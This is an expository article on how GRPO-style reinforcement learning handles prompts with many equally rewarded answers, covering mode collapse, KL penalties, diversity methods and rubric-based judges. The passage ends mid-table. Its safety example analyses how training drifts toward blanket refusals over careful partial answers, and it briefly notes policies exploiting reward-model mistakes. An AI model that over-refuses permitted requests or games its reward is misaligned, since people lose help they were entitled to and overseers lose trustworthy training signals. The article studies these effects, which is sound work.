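# Reinforcement Learning When Many Answers Are Acceptable

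## How reinforcement learning scores answers, and what makes a target narrow or open-ended

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts. A person or a program gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first used it widely to bring the models' answers closer to what people prefer. Since late 2024 they have used it on a much larger scale to improve the models' mathematics and programming. They also use it for safety, training models to refuse dangerous requests but still help with ordinary ones.

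All of these cases use largely the same algorithm but score answers differently. A program can check a sum, but deciding whether advice is good or a reply is safe takes judgment, and many different replies may deserve the same high score.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one and appends it to the text. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers to a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and training shifts probability from some answers to others. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training, and its reward is its numerical score.

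Many current models write out their thinking before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, can run to thousands of tokens and counts as part of the rollout. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a trace in which DeepSeek R1 wrote a page of notes on bowls, sunlight and rhyme schemes before writing a short poem about a goldfish.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a simpler kind of training in which developers collect written examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the answers itself, so nobody has to write a good one in advance. But the policy must sometimes produce a good answer, because the algorithm can only reinforce what it samples.

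Developers usually do both, in that order. Lambert's December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, divides the training of current models into three stages. Pre-training on large amounts of web text produces a base model. The second stage, which overlaps strongly with SFT, trains the model on higher-quality text and full reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning comes last. For DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, it took about 5% as many hours of processor time as pre-training. For Beam, in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many, though much of that time goes into sampling rollouts. Some developers now train a separate specialist model for each domain, then train one final model to match them.

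In mathematics and code, the reward usually comes from a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is correct. One of the textbook's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the final number in a box, and the verifier extracts that number and compares it with 77. In another example, the model must write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The verifier runs the function on inputs with known outputs and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

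Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. It used the existing method for learning from human preferences, but with a verification function instead of the reward model, a separate network that learns to score answers from people's comparisons. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one earned none. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check.

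The *Tulu 3* objective also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model that training started from. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. To calculate the penalty, the software keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same tokens. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, the penalty is critical when the score comes from a reward model, since the policy will otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes. A verifier leaves less to exploit, so developers often weaken or drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, omits it because a model learning to write long reasoning may move far from its starting point anyway.

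### One GRPO update

Most reasoning work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO drops that network and instead samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other.

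Take the prompt about prime numbers, and a policy that often slips in the addition. The software samples a group of rollouts, say eight (*DeepSeekMath* used 64). The verifier scores them. Suppose that two end in 77 and receive 1, and the other six receive 0. The algorithm then computes the mean reward of the group, 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around the mean. For these eight rewards it is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

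- correct rollouts: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong rollouts: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The algorithm now changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the two correct rollouts more likely and the tokens of the six wrong ones less likely. It weights each token by its rollout's advantage, so every token in a rollout gets the same weight. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this equal weighting from first principles and calls it the method's main weakness. If a rollout succeeds because of one good step in the middle, the update reinforces the preamble and the filler along with that step.

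Clipping and the KL penalty limit how much the policy changes. Clipping stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved in the favoured direction by more than a set margin, typically 10 to 20% of its value at the time of sampling. It limits the change in each batch of updates, while the KL penalty, if developers keep it, limits the total drift over training. The software then samples new rollouts from the changed policy and repeats the process.

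The size of the advantages depends on how many rollouts in the group succeed.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

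A lone success gets a large positive weight, and a lone failure gets an equally large negative one. In every row, the group's advantages add up to zero. The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Some software divides by seven instead of eight, which gives +1.62 and −0.54 for the group with two correct answers.

### Groups with equal rewards

Now suppose the prompt is a risky question and all eight replies are safe, so each receives a reward of 1. The mean is also 1, so each reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, and implementations have to avoid dividing by it. *F-GRPO* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, and *OR Else* sets a floor under it. With both methods, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. If one of the eight replies is a curt refusal and another is a careful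 answer that explains the danger and points to help, the update favours neither.

According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), the spread of rewards within a group of rollouts drives the update, and a group without spread is wasted "however many of those rollouts were wrong". A group in which every rollout fails therefore has the same effect as one in which every rollout succeeds. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a question too hard for the policy, where all eight rollouts in a group score zero and teach it nothing, while an easier question uses more rollouts than it needs.

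In mathematics this is mostly a problem of efficiency. Mishra and colleagues even see an advantage in it, because training automatically concentrates on prompts that the policy gets right only some of the time. *DAPO* dealt with the inefficiency by sampling extra prompts and discarding those on which all rollouts succeeded or all failed. This was the last change to its training recipe, and with it the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 42% to 50%.

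Little is lost when every answer in a group gets a sum right, because the policy can evidently do the sum. A group of replies that are all safe is harder to interpret, because they may still differ in ways that the score doesn't measure but that matter a good deal to the person who asked.

A finer score would register it, but normalization can then magnify tiny differences in reward. Suppose that a judge, a language model prompted to score answers, gives two of the eight safe replies 0.92 and the other six 0.90. The mean is 0.905 and the standard deviation about 0.0087, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, as they were for the sum. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a gap of 0.02, which could well be noise in the judge, moves the policy as strongly as the gap between a right and a wrong answer. The constant or floor in the denominator prevents this only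 if it is large compared with the spread. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 doesn't have this problem, because its rewards never differ only slightly.

### How many answers, and how exact a check

The acceptable set of a prompt contains all the answers that deserve full reward. For RLVR, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) formally defines this set as all answers to which the verifier assigns a 1. RLVR then maximizes the total probability that the policy places on the set, averaged over prompts. This objective does not specify how the policy should divide that probability among the answers in the set. A task is a narrow target if its acceptable set is small and an open-ended target if the set is large.

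The number of acceptable answers depends on what the task treats as a different answer. A model can arrive at 77 in many wordings, each a different string of tokens, but for most purposes they are one answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) defines a different answer separately for each type of problem in ModeBench, a benchmark of tasks with several correct solutions. In its arithmetic puzzles, two different routes to the same number count as two solutions, while in its graph problems only a different final answer counts as a different solution.

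The number of acceptable answers is a separate property from how exactly anyone can check whether an answer is acceptable, though the two are easy to confuse. They often go together. A sum has one answer, which a program can check, while an essay has countless good versions and needs a reader to judge it. Code is an exception, because many different programs solve the same problem and a set of tests can verify any of them. This distinction shaped the name RLVR. Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, recounts that the method was originally going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fits mathematics, where there is a single true answer to compare with, but it fits code less well.

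Graph colouring shows that a task can have many correct answers and still be easy to check. The task is to give each point in a network a colour so that no two linked points share one. A triangle with three available colours has 27 possible colourings, of which six are valid, and larger networks can have many more. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a validator that checks that every point has a colour and then checks every link for a clash. The Python problems in ModeBench have several hundred distinct solutions each on average, and the verifier can still check an answer by running the code.

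| Task | Acceptable answers | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Add the primes below 20 | One | Exact: compare with the key |
| Colour a graph | Several, often very many | Exact: inspect every point and link |
| Explain a medical condition to a patient | Very many | Judgment of what the explanation contains and how clear it is |
| Reply to a risky question | Very many | Judgment that the reply contains nothing harmful |

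The remaining combination exists too. The cause of one patient's fatigue may be a single fact that no available test can establish.

The medical explanation is hard to score for the same reason as the economics question Lambert describes. The score has to reflect clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and there is no definitive answer to compare with. Some parts of the explanation can still be checked firmly, such as whether a dose is correct, which is one reason developers split the judgment into a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. A good explanation has to include certain things, but a safe reply only has to leave certain things out, so a great many different replies are acceptable.

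Problems can sometimes be rewritten to make their answers easier to check exactly. Programs that parse mathematical formulas make mistakes, so the *DAPO* team had a language model rewrite its competition problems until every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. It is hard to see how to do the same for advice or prose, and Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, the opening of an online reference book, calls writing "extremely unverifiable". An exact check gives full reward to nearly the same set of answers that deserve it, but a judge gives full reward to some answers that don't deserve it and withholds it from some that do, and the policy learns from those errors too.

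### Mathematics and safety

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, encountered these differences when they used GRPO to train a small model to reason about whether a request is safe to answer. They observe that a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer and few ways to reach it. Many geometry problems, for instance, reduce to using the Pythagorean theorem to find a side of a right triangle. Safety training aims to avoid harmful text, and any number of harmless replies achieve that. If asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, a model can refuse, remark that cocktails are sweet or return a blank page, and none of these replies would be penalized by a score that measures only harm.

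Ties can easily occur under their own scoring. A moderation program rates each answer to a harmful prompt from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm, and every answer that scores below 0.1 on all of them earns the full safety reward. They sample eight answers per prompt, so once the policy is safe most of the time, all eight will often get the same top score.

Having few routes to the answer matters as much as having a single answer. A policy that skips the reasoning will seldom reach 77, so rewarding the right number indirectly rewards working it out. A reply to a risky question, by contrast, can earn the full reward without any reasoning. Kim and colleagues see two dangers in this. Refusing every harmful or ambiguous request may be easier to learn than giving a response suited to each. And because a blanket refusal requires no particular thought, training on such prompts may weaken the model's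 ability to reason.

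## How training chooses among equally rewarded answers

A score that measures only harm gives the same reward to a refusal, a change of subject and a careful partial answer. Training still makes some of these replies more common than others. Which ones become more common depends on how often the policy already gives each reply and on chance in the sampling.

### Many policies with the same score

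Lochab and colleagues prove that every policy that gives only acceptable answers is optimal under RLVR, because the expected reward depends only on the total probability of those answers. If a prompt has four acceptable answers, a policy can always give the first, give each a quarter of the time, or use any other mixture of the four, and its expected reward is 1 in every case. GRPO also does not distinguish among correct answers, because all the correct rollouts in a group receive the same advantage.

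*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that when a single answer has the highest reward, only one policy is optimal, the one that always gives that answer. An arithmetic problem comes close to this case if different wordings of the working count as one answer. If two or more answers tie for the highest reward, infinitely many policies are optimal.

### How sampling widens small differences

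Lochab and colleagues show that when several correct answers earn the same reward, GRPO tends to concentrate probability on whichever is already most probable.

Suppose the algorithm samples K rollouts for a prompt. An answer with probability π appears Kπ times on average, and each appearance of a correct answer adds the same push, A⁺, the advantage of a correct rollout. An answer that appears three times gets three times the push of one that appears once. It becomes more probable, so it appears more often in the next group. For two correct answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, one update changes the logarithm of their ratio on average by

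Δ log(π₁/π₂) = η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the effective learning rate. If π₁ is larger, the change is positive, and it grows as the gap widens. With K = 8, probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and η·A⁺ = 0.01, the logarithm rises by 0.016 and the ratio goes from 3 to about 3.05. The step is small, but the next one starts from a larger gap.

A rare answer may also fail to appear at all. The chance that it appears at least once in K rollouts is 1 − (1 − π)^K, which is close to Kπ when π is far below 1/K. If the algorithm doesn't sample an answer, it doesn't reinforce that answer, which then loses probability as the sampled answers gain it. Once an answer's probability is far below 1/K, it is unlikely to recover.

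Training can concentrate on one answer even when all the answers start out equally likely. Eight rollouts cannot divide equally among three answers, so one gets ahead by chance. Lochab and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws coloured balls and adds more of the colours drawn, so an early lead makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. They also tested the mechanism on a small artificial policy with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability exactly. GRPO concentrated on the correct output that started ahead, or on an arbitrary one when all three started equal.

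The derivation assumes that the policy chooses from a short list of answers, and that each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, that determines its probability. In a real language model, all answers share the same parameters, so reinforcing one can raise or lower the probability of others. The derivation also counts all texts that use the same strategy as one answer. Without that grouping, almost every long text would have a probability far below 1/K, and the threshold would mean little.

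The derivation also leaves out the KL penalty and holds A⁺ fixed, although A⁺ depends on how many rollouts in the group succeed. When all of them succeed, A⁺ is zero and the drift stops, but nothing moves the ratios back.

### An illustration with refusals

In a hypothetical example, the starting policy answers a risky question unsafely with probability 0.58, refuses with probability 0.30, redirects to a safer topic with probability 0.10, and gives a careful partial answer with probability 0.02. Each of the three safe replies gets a reward of 1, and the unsafe answer gets 0.

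If training removed the unsafe answer and left the others in their starting proportions, refusal would have 71% of the probability (0.30/0.42) and the partial answer would have 5%. Refusal would be the most likely answer only because the starting model already refuses often, and nobody has judged it the best reply.

Sampling then adds to refusals' lead. Among groups of eight answers, 94% contain at least one refusal, but only about 15% contain the partial answer. The update cannot reinforce the partial answer in the other 85%.

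The advantages in every GRPO group add up to zero, so the safe replies together gain as much as the unsafe answer loses. They share this gain according to how often each appears. With small steps and no KL penalty, refusal's share of the toy policy's safe replies rises on average from 71% to about 95% by the time 99% of all replies are safe. At that point, the partial answer makes up 0.6% of all replies and appears in about one group in twenty.

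The evidence for this mechanism comes from tasks with exact verifiers, so applying it to refusals is an inference. Real safety training differs in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. A judge seldom gives equal scores, and the small differences may favour one kind of reply. Refusals to different questions are also very similar, so reinforcing a refusal to one question may make refusals to others more likely, which a model of a single prompt leaves out.

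### What a KL penalty preserves

Adding a KL penalty removes the tie. The objective becomes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, π_ref, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. Setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

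log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant

or, equivalently, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Training should therefore multiply each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two answers with equal rewards get the same factor, so their ratio stays where it started.

In the illustration, setting β to 0.2 multiplies each safe reply's probability by e⁵, or about 148, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The resulting policy is as safe as the one that drifted without a penalty, but the safe replies keep their original proportions to one another.

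| Reply | Start | Optimum with KL penalty, β = 0.2 | Average drift without penalty, at 99% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 30% | 71% | 94% |
| Redirection | 10% | 24% | 4% |
| Careful partial answer | 2% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Unsafe answer | 58% | 1% | 1% |

As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its invalid answers removed. In one of Dymetman's examples, which has five answers, the three valid ones start with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18% and end at 20%, 44% and 36%.

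Dymetman argues that real training may miss the filtered model even with a very small β, because a neural network can represent only some distributions. Among the imperfect policies it can represent, a small β favours the most accurate one, even if that policy has collapsed. In the five-answer example, one candidate policy is 93% valid and close to the filtered proportions. Another is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. For β below about 0.06, the second candidate scores higher.

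A penalty also preserves any imbalance in the starting model. The optimum in the illustration still refuses 71% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more broadly that with weak regularization and equal verifiable rewards, the optimal distribution itself tends to be concentrated.

The protection weakens further if rewards differ even slightly. The formula multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the gap between their rewards. With β = 0.01, a gap of 0.02 multiplies the ratio by about 7.4. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove more generally that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. The same holds when the penalty uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, a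 symmetric relative of KL. A fixed penalty therefore can't guarantee that several strategies keep substantial probability.

### Measuring the loss of alternatives

D'Aliberti and colleagues could use ModeBench to test whether real models concentrate in this way, because its verifier checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it represents.

The benchmark has five kinds of problem: colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing a Python function that returns factors, solving an equation by choosing steps from a menu, and planning a meal from a pantry under dietary limits. Each kind has five difficulty levels, with 384 training and 128 test problems per level. In the Python problems, two programs that return the same numbers count as one solution even if their code differs.

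Counting distinct correct answers would mix up diversity and accuracy, because a policy that is right more often has more chances to produce something new. The authors therefore use pairwise correct-mode diversity, or PCMD. This is the probability that two correct answers to the same prompt represent different solutions:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the policy's correct answers. If all correct answers are the same solution, PCMD is 0. With two equally common solutions it is 0.5, and with m of them it is 1 − 1/m. In the refusal illustration, the safe replies start with a PCMD of 0.43 and drift down to 0.09.

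D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO and two related algorithms on each of the five kinds of problem, repeating every run with five random seeds. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model could solve 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, it could do so for as few as 22. Because they measured the same model before and after training, this is good evidence that the training caused the decline, at least on tasks of this kind.

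They also tested seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On levels 1 to 3, these models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, but their mean PCMD was only 0.232, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common solutions. The most diverse model with fewer than two billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27% of its prompts correctly. These results show that the frontier models concentrate on few solutions, but not why, because nobody outside the companies can compare the models with their earlier versions.

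Asking a model the same question repeatedly produces few new answers. On the level 3 graph problems, all 1,024 colourings from GPT-5.6 Sol were valid, but eight attempts at a problem gave an average of 1.16 different ones. On the Python problems, 512 attempts found between one and four of the several hundred solutions. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, can reveal more solutions but sometimes lowers accuracy. Combining answers from two models also finds more solutions, since the models tend to produce different ones.

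### Ways to keep several answers

The remedies change different parts of training. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, gives larger updates to rare correct answers. Re:Max, from d'Aliberti and colleagues, stores solutions so the model can keep practising them. FlowRL and its successor GFlowRL train the model to match a whole distribution of answers.

UCPO's objective adds a penalty for dividing probability unevenly within the acceptable set:

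log Z − τ · KL(u‖q)

Here Z is the total probability of the acceptable answers, q is how the policy divides that probability among them, u is an equal division, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. For any τ above zero, the single best policy gives every acceptable answer equally often and never gives an unacceptable one.

In each group, UCPO gives the correct rollouts the same total positive push as GRPO, but weights each rollout's share partly by the inverse of its probability. Suppose a group in the illustration contains three refusals, one redirection and some unsafe answers. GRPO gives each safe rollout a quarter of the push, so refusals get three quarters in total. With τ = 1, UCPO gives each refusal a sixth and the redirection a half, so refusals also get half in total.

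Lochab and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. They measured Pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, and Pass@64, the share of problems on which at least one of 64 attempts is correct. Compared with GRPO, average Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Pass@1 hardly changed for the two larger models but fell from 41.8% to 39.7% for the smallest. Correct solutions also shared fewer equations. A simpler method, which rewards randomness across all answers, made correct solutions less diverse in this respect than GRPO did, presumably because it also makes wrong answers more likely.

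UCPO has two limits that matter for open-ended targets. First, it can only reweight answers that appear in the group, so in the illustration it would still miss the partial answer 85% of the time at the start. Second, it computes the probability of each complete text, so an oddly worded refusal has a low probability and receives a high weight, even though it means the same to the person asking as a refusal in more common wording.

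Re:Max addresses the first limit by storing one example of each new solution the policy finds to a training prompt, up to 16 per prompt. Training alternates between ordinary reinforcement learning on new rollouts and imitation of the stored examples, much as in SFT. Every stored solution gets the same weight, however often the policy found it. The policy can therefore keep learning from a stored solution without sampling it again.

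On the smallest model that d'Aliberti and colleagues trained, which had half a billion parameters, Re:Max made at least one success in eight attempts 90% more likely than Dr. GRPO did, and the effective number of solutions rose 1.9-fold. Replay also improved both measures for models with one and three billion parameters. On the half-billion model, eight other methods, including UCPO, improved results on some kinds of problem but did worse on average. The test favoured replay in some ways, because replay does extra computation and its software identifies exactly which solution each answer represents.

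Part of replay's benefit comes from weighting solutions equally. Replaying solutions in proportion to how often the policy found them led the model to recover about 0.6 fewer solutions per graph problem. A KL penalty, tested at various strengths as an alternative to replay, lowered accuracy on average when it was strong enough to preserve as much diversity as replay. But the penalty did better than replay on the Python and pantry problems, where the starting model already had a broad range of solutions.

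In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) aim to train the policy to sample answers in proportion to an exponential of their reward. In its simplest form, this target would make equally rewarded answers equally likely. But the version they train multiplies the target by the starting model's probabilities, giving π_ref · exp(βr). (Their β multiplies the reward, so a large value means a weak pull towards the starting model.) Apart from an adjustment for answer length, this has the same form as the optimum with a KL penalty, so it keeps the starting ratios among equally good answers. In the illustration, refusal would remain 71% of the safe replies under FlowRL's target, compared with a third under UCPO's.

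Unlike GRPO, FlowRL computes how far the policy's probability for each rollout is from the target and reduces the square of that gap. If all rewards in a group are equal, GRPO without a KL penalty makes no update, but FlowRL still lowers the probability of answers that have gained too much relative to the starting model. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% when trained with FlowRL and 38.3% with GRPO, although GRPO did better on one of the six. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated FlowRL's solutions nearly twice as diverse as those of the closest competitor.

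FlowRL needs the constant that makes the target probabilities add up to 1 to calculate the gap, and it trains a small extra network to estimate it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GFlowRL* that this network did almost nothing useful. Replacing its output with random noise changed average accuracy from 35.6% to 36.2%. The network also made training unstable, with enormous gradients in 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL keeps the same target but replaces the network with an average over the rollouts already in the group. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, 144 points above its FlowRL counterpart. These results cover accuracy and stability and don't show that GFlowRL preserves more solutions.

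It is also uncertain how well FlowRL preserves different answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL minimizes the KL divergence in the direction that averages over the policy's own answers. A policy that has dropped one of the target's answers never samples it, so the omission adds little to the divergence. Measuring the divergence in the other direction would penalize the omission heavily, but it requires samples from the target, which nobody can draw directly. Their method, DMPO, approximates this second divergence within each group of rollouts, so it also depends on what the policy samples.

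| Method | Aim among equally rewarded answers | Extra information it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO | Equal shares | None beyond the correct rollouts | Cannot reweight answers it doesn't sample |
| Re:Max | Equal practice of every solution found | Which solution each answer represents | Stores only what the policy finds |
| FlowRL, GFlowRL | Roughly the starting ratios | Probabilities under the starting model | Keeps the starting model's imbalance |

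Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose changing the reward itself. They divide each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a rare success gets a larger reward than a common one. They regard a KL penalty as a poor substitute because it only opposes the pressure to concentrate and needs careful tuning. Applying their method to open-ended text would first require deciding which replies count as the same outcome, and Re:Max has the same difficulty.

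### When variety is worth having

Diversity helps most clearly when someone can generate many attempts and pick the best. If a program can test 64 candidate solutions and keep one that works, a policy that repeats a single approach wastes most of those attempts. Li and colleagues studied routing and similar optimization problems, which have many feasible answers but few good ones. DMPO's solutions scored 43.9% on the study's quality measure, compared with 40.1% for GRPO's. These answers differed in quality, and exploring several helped the policy find better ones.

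Keeping several answers in use also helps if some of them are later ruled out. Lochab and colleagues prove that giving every acceptable answer equal probability provides the best worst-case guarantee. If one of three answers is ruled out, a uniform policy is still right two thirds of the time, while a policy that gives one answer 95% of the time may be right only 5% of the time. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested something similar by withdrawing a colour or an ingredient after a model had produced eight answers. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left.

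Diversity may also protect accuracy during training. Huang and colleagues observed abrupt drops in accuracy late in training across two model families and five training methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They attribute the drops to the loss of distinct strategies, and could detect the problem before accuracy fell by measuring how similar the rollouts' gradients had become. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with several solution methods for each problem and balances progress among them. It improved results by up to 13.4 percentage points. But another language model writes those prompts in advance, so some of the gain may come from the hints they contain rather than from diversity.

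An open-ended task does not necessarily need a diverse policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, expected FlowRL to do well on moral dilemmas, where several conclusions are defensible. They trained two models with rewards from a small judge that checked each answer against a rubric. DAPO, which simply maximizes reward, beat FlowRL in every comparison. For example, the first model scored 0.67 on the practical dilemmas with DAPO and 0.60 with FlowRL. They also mapped the highly rewarded answers to a few example questions according to meaning, and found that the moral answers lay closer together than the mathematical ones.

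A moral dilemma may allow many conclusions, but if its rubric rewards much the same considerations in every answer, the set of rewarded answers is narrower than it looks. The scores measured average quality, so they could not show an advantage in variety. DAPO also differs from FlowRL in more than how it handles diversity, and FlowRL did beat plain GRPO. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that methods that preserve variety automatically do better on open-ended tasks.

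One good answer is often enough for a person who asks one question and reads one reply. A patient who gets a clear explanation of a diagnosis gains little from the model's ability to explain it in nine other ways. D'Aliberti and colleagues also caution that more solutions are not inherently better, since a different solution can pass the verifier and still be risky or costly.

The refusal example is different because its three safe replies are unlikely to be equally useful. A uniform policy would refuse, redirect and answer carefully a third of the time each, so chance would determine which reply each person gets. If the careful answer is the best, it should receive a higher reward. Preserving variety then matters mainly because the policy has to keep producing that answer often enough for training to reinforce it.

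## Scoring answers that have no answer key

A careful partial answer can score higher than a refusal only if the scoring method distinguishes between them. On open-ended tasks, a model usually reads and scores the answer. Developers choose the information that model is given and the form of its judgment, and five arrangements are common.

| Method | What the scoring model reads | What it returns | Main cost |
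|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Prompt and answer | A number on no fixed scale | Many human comparisons, collected before training |
| Judge giving an overall grade | Prompt and answer | A grade, often 1 to 10 | One judge call per rollout |
| Judge with a reference | Prompt, answer and a model answer | A grade, often 1 to 10 | A good answer written for every prompt |
| Judge with a rubric | Prompt, answer and criteria | A yes or no per criterion, or one grade | A rubric, usually a new one for every prompt |
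| Pairwise comparison | Prompt and two answers, often with criteria | Which is better, sometimes by how much | Up to 28 comparisons for eight rollouts |

### Reward models and overall grades

To build a preference reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a network to give each answer a number, r, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

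P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. During reinforcement learning, the network scores each rollout separately. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, and it doesn't affect GRPO either, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score.

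Once the network is trained, scoring an answer takes little computation, but collecting the comparisons to train it takes a lot of work. One reward model used as a baseline in *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) learned from 26 million pairs. The network also outputs only a single number, with no reasons for the score. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), these networks tend to pick up superficial features of the preferred answers, such as length and formatting.

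A judge needs no such training. In the simplest version, developers prompt a language model to rate an answer from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent) and rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. The prompt doesn't specify what a good answer contains, so the judge has to work that out and may get it wrong. The scale is also coarse, since with only ten possible ratings, some of 16 rollouts must tie.

A reference answer gives the judge facts it may lack, such as the right dose of a drug. But a person or a stronger model has to write one for every prompt. The reference is also only one of the acceptable answers, so a judge that compares responses with it may mark down an equally good response that takes another approach.

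### From a reference answer to a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues turn the reference into a list of things to check. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

A language model reads the question and the reference answer and writes a rubric, which has 7.5 criteria on average. It labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the software converts these labels to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Pitfalls are common mistakes, phrased so that an answer earns the credit by avoiding them. (*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead gives faults negative weights and divides the score by the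 sum of the positive weights.) Each criterion must make sense by itself, so that a judge can check it without specialist knowledge. For example, a criterion should be "recommends about 150 mEq" rather than "recommends a safe dose".

That dose comes from a question in the medical training set about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because rapid correction is dangerous. The example below uses four of the original rubric's seven criteria, slightly shortened, and three invented answers.

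| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

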